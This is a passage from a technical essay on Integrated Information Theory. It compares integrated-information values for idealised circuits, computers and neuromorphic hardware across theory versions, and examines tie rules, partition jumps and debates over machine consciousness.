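The claim about brains needs another premise, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the physical Church–Turing thesis. It holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could in principle simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. This is stronger than the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only mathematical functions. If the physical thesis is false for brains, a computer might be unable to do everything a person does, and the case of a perfect but unconscious simulation would never arise. Findlay and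 colleagues need the premise only for this extreme case, since the result for PQRS does not depend on it.

### Whether one design can stand for all

The most direct objection is that a model with a single multiplexer and a small memory cannot represent every digital machine. Modern processors have many cores that work at once, and much AI software runs on chips with large arrays of arithmetic units, which have no counterpart in the model.

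A proponent can reply that the arrays often have the same weakness. In systolic arrays, a common design, data enter at the edges and pass from cell to cell in fixed directions. Cells further along do not send signals back, so the array as a whole has a φs of 0, like a feedforward network. Each cell may still contain small loops where it stores its running total. This supports the prediction for systolic arrays, but the argument has to be made separately for each kind of chip.

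Reconfigurable chips, such as field-programmable gate arrays, are a harder case. The user loads a file that sets each logic cell's function and the connections between cells. The file stays in memory cells that affect the logic cells but are not affected by them. When the analyst tests the logic cells as a candidate system, the stored file is a background condition that determines their transition table.

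Suppose the file configures 420 cells as a 20 by 21 grid of XOR gates, with every gate at 0. If each cell counts as one unit, the grid has a φs of about 17 ibits. A different file could configure the same cells as a chain, which has a φs of 0. The same chip would have different φs values depending on the file loaded into its memory. The conclusion that software makes no difference therefore depends on the central lookup in the 117-unit machine and does not hold for all digital hardware.

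Even conventional parts can have a large Φ under some descriptions. Some computers of the 1970s stored the text for their displays in shift registers whose output fed back into their input. If each of 1,024 stages counts as one ideal unit that copies its predecessor, the ring has a φs of only 2 ibits but a Φ of at least 1,024. A proponent could object that a stage may not qualify as a unit, because it contains several parts that load at different moments, like D and B in the miniature. That may well be correct, but the result would again depend on the rule for what counts as a unit.

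### Scoring a real chip

The proof that φs is exactly 0 applies only to an idealised machine, whose gates update together. In the transistors and wires of a manufactured chip, influence is not strictly one-way. For example, the gates that a clock drives draw current from it and slightly affect its signal. The φs of a real computer may therefore be very small rather than exactly 0. Even then, the computer would not count as one large conscious entity, because any part with a higher φs would exclude the whole.

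Marshall and colleagues see calculation, more than measurement, as the main difficulty with artificial systems. An engineer can derive a chip's transition table from its design, which no one can do for a brain, but the search needed to calculate a processor's integrated information would take far too long.

They propose using the network's structure to reduce the number of partitions, and estimating φs from random samples with a stated margin of error. They would first test these methods on networks small enough for an exact answer. Several simpler measures of integrated information exist, but Marshall and colleagues warn that no one has systematically validated them against φs, so researchers cannot rely on them to test the theory.

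The evidence also has a selection effect. The bottlenecks that make a computer score low also make its score possible to calculate. Machines without bottlenecks would be the most likely to score high, but researchers cannot yet analyze them at this size. Successful calculations would therefore overrepresent low scores, even if high-scoring machines were common.

### Neuromorphic hardware

IIT allows for consciousness outside living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports that Tononi and Koch expect a neuromorphic device to be conscious if its connections and dynamics resemble a brain's. Neuromorphic hardware uses electronic parts that work somewhat like neurons, with memory and processing spread across the chip.

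In the talk abstract *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch goes further and says that building human-level consciousness requires such an architecture. No calculation comparable to the one for the 117-unit computer yet supports this positive claim. In future work, Marshall and colleagues want to program a neuromorphic model to simulate a small target system and then compare the two cause–effect structures.

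They allow for three results: the model might have no significant structure, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or a rich structure that matches it. In the second case, the theory would imply that the device has an experience unconnected to what it appears to be doing.

Marshall and colleagues also plan to build controlled randomness into both systems, because circuits of ideal gates score 0 under the 2025 revision of the formula.

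Neuromorphic chips could score differently under IIT depending on how they are built. BrainScaleS, the platform that Marshall and colleagues propose to use, has separate analogue circuits for its neurons. Intel's Loihi chips update many simulated neurons in turn on each shared digital core. A design like Loihi's has bottlenecks similar to those in an ordinary computer, so it could have a low score under IIT.

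### What the result can show about consciousness

Findlay and colleagues contrast their finding with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The calculation shows that IIT and this view are incompatible, but it provides no evidence about which is correct. A functionalist can use the same result against IIT by arguing that a theory that denies experience to a perfect simulation of a person must be wrong.

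Marshall and colleagues accept that confidence in the extrapolation depends on how well the theory does in humans. The main success they cite is the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response, recorded on the scalp, when researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. Marshall and colleagues count this as support for IIT because the theory had predicted that consciousness needs both integration and a large repertoire of states.

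The index is useful, but like the other human experiments, it cannot be used to decide between IIT and functionalism, because a brain that responds more simply to the pulse has also lost many of its functions.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, criticised the claim that a flawless simulation of a brain must lack consciousness. He used variations on a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial substitutes that respond exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and she continues to say that she is conscious.

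IIT's prediction depends on how the substitutes work. If each is a separate device, connects to the same neighbours and qualifies as one unit, the transition table and the experience stay the same. If the substitutes are only antennas linked to one central computer, each replacement moves part of the brain's causal structure into a machine like the 117-unit one. Her experience would shrink or break up at some point, but she could never report a change.

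Shanahan also finds a tension in how the theory treats self-knowledge. IIT starts from the claim that each person's own experience is immediate and impossible to doubt. But a simulated person would make the same claim for the same apparent reasons and, according to IIT, would be mistaken. If the processes that produce this claim can run equally well without consciousness, it is hard to see how the claim could express knowledge of consciousness.

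In their paper on free will, Tononi and colleagues answer that only something that exists for itself can properly be a cause. On this view, a person's conscious decision to speak causes her words, whereas the same words from a computer have many separate causes in its transistors. The answer is consistent, but it relies on the theory's own account of existence and causation, so it gives a doubter no new reason to accept that the two statements differ in origin.

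Shanahan recommends waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious, and he does not conclude that functionalism is right. His recommendation is reasonable as advice about how people will come to use the word "conscious", but it leaves open whether IIT's prediction is true, because under IIT the system's behaviour would not be evidence.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a stored-program computer "may or may not" qualify as conscious, depending on how its hardware and the virtual level its software creates are organised. Hardware still matters, as it does in IIT, but a simulated system is not excluded merely because it runs on a conventional machine.

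The virtual level in the miniature computer is the simulated NOT gate. This gate doesn't count under IIT because D and B do not qualify as a unit, but it could count under a theory that gives weight to virtual organisation. Both theories would start from the same gates and transition table, so more precise measurements of the machine could not decide between them.

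## How the results depend on the version of the theory and on ties

Some values in the worked examples follow from the wiring alone, but others depend on the version of the formulas or on a rule for choosing between tied candidates. Values in this section without a named source are hand calculations using the formulas of the stated version.

### The feedforward zero

IIT 3.0 was the first version of the theory to assign zero integrated information to feedforward networks. Six years earlier, Balduzzi and Tononi analyzed a tree-shaped feedforward network whose signals converge on one final unit. They found a φ of 0.3 bits when no unit is firing and 1 bit when all units are firing. Both values match those of a tree of seven two-input AND gates, which scores 0 in every later version.

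The 2008 measure compares how precisely the present state identifies the previous one in the whole network and in its separate parts. It treats signals between parts as noise. In the tree, the weakest division separates one of the two main branches from the final gate. If every gate is at 1, the final gate's output shows that both gates feeding it were at 1 a step earlier. After the division, it still shows this for the gate in its own part, but the gate in the other part could have been at 0 or 1, so the loss is 1 bit. If every gate is at 0, the final gate's output shows only that its two inputs were not both 1, and the loss is ⅓ of a bit.

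Adding a second final gate raises the lower value from 0.3 to 0.5 bits, but φ falls to 0 if the new gate duplicates the first. Balduzzi and Tononi also describe grid-like feedforward networks that have no single final gate and whose φ grows with network size. They called feedforward designs inefficient but did not rule out high φ in them.

*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) outlines the IIT 3.0 algorithm, which includes two later changes relevant to this result. The algorithm cuts connections in one direction at a time, and it assigns each mechanism the smaller of its cause and effect values.

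One-way cuts are enough to make Φ zero, even if the measure considers only causes, because cutting the missing return path changes nothing. Requiring both a cause and an effect is not enough without one-way cuts. In a chain of three COPY gates, the middle gate has both, and every two-way cut destroys at least one of them, so the chain would have a positive Φ in IIT 3.0 if only two-way cuts were allowed.

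Albantakis and colleagues justify one-way cuts by their requirement that every part of a system both affect the rest and respond to it. They make this argument without mentioning feedforward networks, so the proponents had a reason for the change that did not depend on the result for those networks.

No observation forced the change, however. Balduzzi and Tononi had already used causes alone to propose explanations for the loss of consciousness in generalized seizures and early sleep. They also started from the unity of experience, but took it to mean that a system must not decompose into causally independent parts, a requirement that a feedforward tree meets. Albantakis and colleagues say that the theory's main tenets have stayed the same since the early versions, while their mathematical translation has become more accurate. By that account, the theory now excludes the integrated feedforward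 networks it once allowed, even though it still starts from the same property of experience.

The change also affects counters. Balduzzi and Tononi's four-unit binary counter had a φ of 4 bits or 0.19 bits, depending on its state. The counter as a whole now has a φ of 0 because signals between its units run only one way.

### Tied causes and effects in IIT 3.0

The 2014 formulas (IIT 3.0) can give one circuit several values of Φ. Each concept includes a set of units for its cause and a set for its effect. The method selects the sets with the highest φ, but several sets often tie. Tied sets have the same φ but different probability distributions, and Φ depends on those distributions.

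Hanson and Walker's main example has an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B, each of which reads both gates. In state 00, A's output of 0 means that A and B were not both 1 a step earlier. The cause has a φ of 1/6 whether the purview is A, B or the pair AB. The three possible effects also tie with one another.

Hanson and Walker show what the choice does to this one concept by measuring its distance from a concept that constrains nothing:

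| Cause and effect chosen for gate A | Distance, cause side | Distance, effect side | φ × total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cover the pair AB | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/36, about 0.139 |
| both cover A alone | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5/72, about 0.069 |

Gate B also has three tied causes and three tied effects, so the uncut circuit has 81 possible structures. Each cut circuit has its own ties. Hanson and Walker's program, which follows every tied option, finds 83 different values of Φ for the pair, including 0.

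The result is zero when none of the chosen causes and effects depends on a connection that the cut removes. Suppose the cut removes the wire from B to A. If A's cause and effect are both on A, and B's effect is on B, the cut leaves every concept unchanged. If the analyst places B's effect on A instead, the same cut eliminates that effect.

Hanson and Walker applied the program to ten systems from the literature. Only the pair of COPY gates had a single value of Φ. Three systems had both zero and positive values, so the formulas do not determine whether they are conscious. One of the three is a three-unit part of a model of cell division in yeast, with a published Φ of 0.09 and 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83. The OR, AND and XOR triangle has several possible values besides the published 1.92, but none is 0.

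Oizumi and colleagues proposed choosing the largest purview, because it specifies more units for the same φ. PyPhi follows this rule and takes the first candidate on its list if the largest purviews also tie. It returns 0.09 for the AND and OR pair. Choosing the largest purview settles most ties in circuits of two-input gates, but Hanson and Walker show that it fails for three majority gates that each take input from all three. Moon proposed discarding every tied purview instead. Hanson and Walker object that this gives the AND and OR pair a Φ of 0, although the pair is clearly integrated.

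They also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but their count is wrong. For three units, which have eight states, their formulas give 40,320 purviews and at most 64 probability distributions. The correct numbers are 7 purviews and 6,435 distributions. Nobody yet knows how often ties would matter in a large system of unequal, noisy units.

### Ties in IIT 4.0

Under the 2023 formulas, the AND and OR pair has a φs of 0 in every state, without any ties. If the AND gate, A, is 0, it stays 0 whatever the OR gate, B, does, so cutting the wire from B to A has no effect on the next step. If both gates are 1, B stays 1 whatever A does. The remaining state, 10, has no possible predecessor. Hanson and Walker judge the pair integrated because each gate's inputs matter in some states, whereas under IIT 4.0 only their effect in the current state counts.

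IIT 4.0 also relies less on distributions, because its Φ is a sum of φ values. Albantakis and colleagues give rules for several kinds of ties. When partitions tie, for example, they choose the one with the largest raw loss.

Balduzzi and Tononi had used the opposite rule. When several partitions shared the lowest normalized value in 2008, they selected the one with the lowest value before normalization. Applying that rule to the 2023 formulas would lower several of the results for ideal gates:

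| Circuit and state | φs, largest loss wins | φs, smallest loss wins |
|---|---|---|
| COPY pair, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring of six COPY gates, any state | 2 | 1 |
| XOR triangle, 000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| OR, AND and XOR triangle, 100 | 0.415 | 0.21 |
| Shift-register coin counter, 100 | 2 | 2 |

The counter has the same value under both rules because all of its weakest partitions cause the same loss. Its value therefore equals that of the COPY pair under one rule and is twice as large under the other.

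The older rule, from 2008, also applies to Aaronson's matrix example, whose Φ he considered undefined without a tie rule. Combined with his definition, it gives a Φ of 2 log₂ p, the information held by two units, however many units the system has. It does not change the result for his modified matrix, where the weakest division is no longer in doubt.

Some ties can still change Φ in IIT 4.0. The XOR triangle in state 000 could have followed 000 or 111, and both candidates have equal integrated information, so choosing the larger value doesn't break the tie. If the cause state is 000, Φ is 9.5 ibits. If it is 111, the causes and effects no longer specify the same units in the same states, so fewer of them overlap and Φ falls to 7 ibits. Extending the principle of maximal existence would select 000, which gives the higher Φ, but the principle is an assumption. The 2022 preprint also doesn't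 resolve the tie in the joint effect of two AND inputs.

### Jumps in φs

Exact ties occur only between ideal or precisely matched units. That might seem to make them harmless in practice, but a near-tie can be worse, because a tiny change then decides which partition wins. He and colleagues studied this in networks of four noisy parity units. (They report φs in bits, which are the same size as ibits.)

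In the first example, each unit reads the other three and is correct with probability 421/512, about 0.822. Replacing all of one unit's inputs with noise loses 0.33 bits across 3 possible connections. Doing the same to all four units loses four times as much across 12 connections. Both cuts have the same ratio of loss to possible connections, and the tie is resolved by taking the larger loss, so φs is 1.13 bits with the cap from the 2025 revision (1.31 without it). If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable, the cut to that unit alone has the lowest ratio, and φs drops to 0.33 bits.

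The jump does not depend on four equal units or on the tie rule. He and colleagues prove that a similar jump occurs in a less symmetric parity network, where the reliabilities are about 0.80, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.82. Two partitions compete there:

| Partition | Raw loss (bits) | Possible connections cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise on the inputs of unit 3 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.089 |
| noise on the inputs of units 1, 3 and 4 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.089 |

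If unit 3 becomes slightly less reliable, the cut through its inputs has the lower ratio, and φs is 0.27. If it becomes slightly more reliable, the other partition has the lower ratio, and φs is 0.89. The ratios change smoothly and cross, but φs jumps because the method selects a partition by its ratio and reports its raw loss. The two raw losses differ by a factor of 10 ÷ 3. The jump persists when all 64 transition probabilities of the network vary independently within a small range.

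To find out how common jumps are, He and colleagues generated 400 random networks of four noisy threshold units. Of these, 317 had a positive φs in at least one state. From each such state they varied the network's settings in random directions and found 849 jumps along 1,976 paths. Nearly all the jumps (99%) changed φs by 25% to 100%. Most were the size expected from a switch of partition. Jumps to or from zero instead came from a change in the cause state or effect state that the system specifies.

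The method divides the loss by the number of connections because it would otherwise tend to cut off single units. But it could still use the same quantity to select the partition and to report the result. He and colleagues tested a variant that uses the raw loss for both, and in parity networks this value changes smoothly except where the specified states switch. Reporting the lowest ratio would also remove the jumps between partitions. The 2008 version of the theory, like IIT 4.0, selected by one quantity and reported another. IIT 3.0 used the same system-level quantity for both, and its ambiguity was in the choice of purviews.

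The 2025 revision does not remove the mismatch. The formula for selecting the partition in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* also appears to contain a misprint, because it takes the maximum of the ratio where the text describes the minimum. He and colleagues follow the text and note that using the maximum would give different values.

Jumps make φs hard to measure. When He and colleagues fitted model networks to simulated data, some models predicted the data almost perfectly but had a φs that was off by more than 20%. Lower bounds are more reliable. At the tie between four equal units, 65,536 observed transitions were enough to establish that φs exceeds 0.31 bits, and every simulated dataset on both sides of the jump supported this bound.

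A defender of IIT can reply that φs only identifies the complex, while the distinctions and relations determine the experience. He and colleagues checked this in the network of equal units by lowering one unit's reliability by 0.0001. The full cause–effect structure changed by 0.02%, and the same four units remained the complex. In this case, the theory implies almost no change in experience.

The reply works only if the complex stays the same. If another candidate that shares some of its units had a φs of 0.5, the drop in the complex's φs from 1.13 to 0.33 would make that candidate the new complex and replace the whole structure at once. The check by He and colleagues covers only one network, so it does not show how often this happens.

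### The circuits under each version

The table gives only system-level values, because the new Φ of IIT 4.0 has no counterpart in the 2008 version of the theory. The gates are ideal unless the table says otherwise, an asterisk marks a hand calculation, and "unknown" means no value was found. The columns have different scales, so only the zeros and the order of values within each column can be compared across columns.

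| Circuit and state | φ, 2008 | Φ, IIT 3.0 | φs, 2023 | φs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY gate that reads a randomly driven unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree of seven AND gates, all 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree of seven AND gates, all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-unit binary counter | 4 or 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COPY pair, 10 | 2* | 1 | 2* | 0 |
| AND and OR pair, 00 | 0.58* | 83 values, including 0 | 0* | 0* |
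| AND triangle, 001 | 3 | 0.5 or less | 0* | 0* |
| XOR triangle, 000 | 2* | 1.875 | 1.5* | 0* |
| OR, AND and XOR triangle, 100 | 2* | 1.92 | 0.415* | 0* |
| 20 by 20 XOR grid, all 0 | 20 | unknown | below 0.0004* | 0 |
| Ring of six noisy COPY gates, Abcdef | unknown | unknown | 1.74 | 0.16* |
| Four equal noisy parity units | unknown | unknown | 1.31* | 1.13 |
| The same, with one unit very slightly worse | unknown | unknown | 0.33* | 0.33 |
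| 117-unit computer, as a whole | unknown | unknown | 0 | 0* |

The most stable result is that integrated information is zero in circuits where some unit cannot influence another, even indirectly. This holds in all three later versions, whatever the tie rule. If the wiring is one-way except for a faint return signal, the value is still close to zero. The cut through that signal has a ratio close to zero, and the selected partition must have a ratio at least as low. Because that partition can cut only a limited number of connections, its raw loss is also close to zero.

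Positive values are less secure, although a switch between partitions cannot turn a positive φs into zero, because it changes the value by at most a factor equal to the number of units. A loop in the wiring does not guarantee a positive value, as the AND and OR pair shows, and the result can differ from state to state. It also depends on the version of the theory. Under the 2023 formulas, a self-copying gate scores highest, at 1 ibit, when it never errs. The 2025 revision gives ideal loops a score of 0, so the gate's highest score is now about 0.43 ibits, reached when it errs roughly a quarter of the time.

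Exact values and rankings are the results most likely to change between versions of the theory. In the 2008 version, the AND triangle in state 001 had the highest φ possible for three units. In the 2023 version its value is 0, because when A and B are both 0, gate C cannot affect the next state of either. The COPY pair and the mixed triangle also switched order. In IIT 3.0 the pair had a value of 1 and the triangle 1.92, but in the 2023 version the pair has 2 and the triangle 0.415. When the triangle is in state 100, a COPY pair forms inside it, and this reversal determines whether the pair can replace the triangle as the complex.
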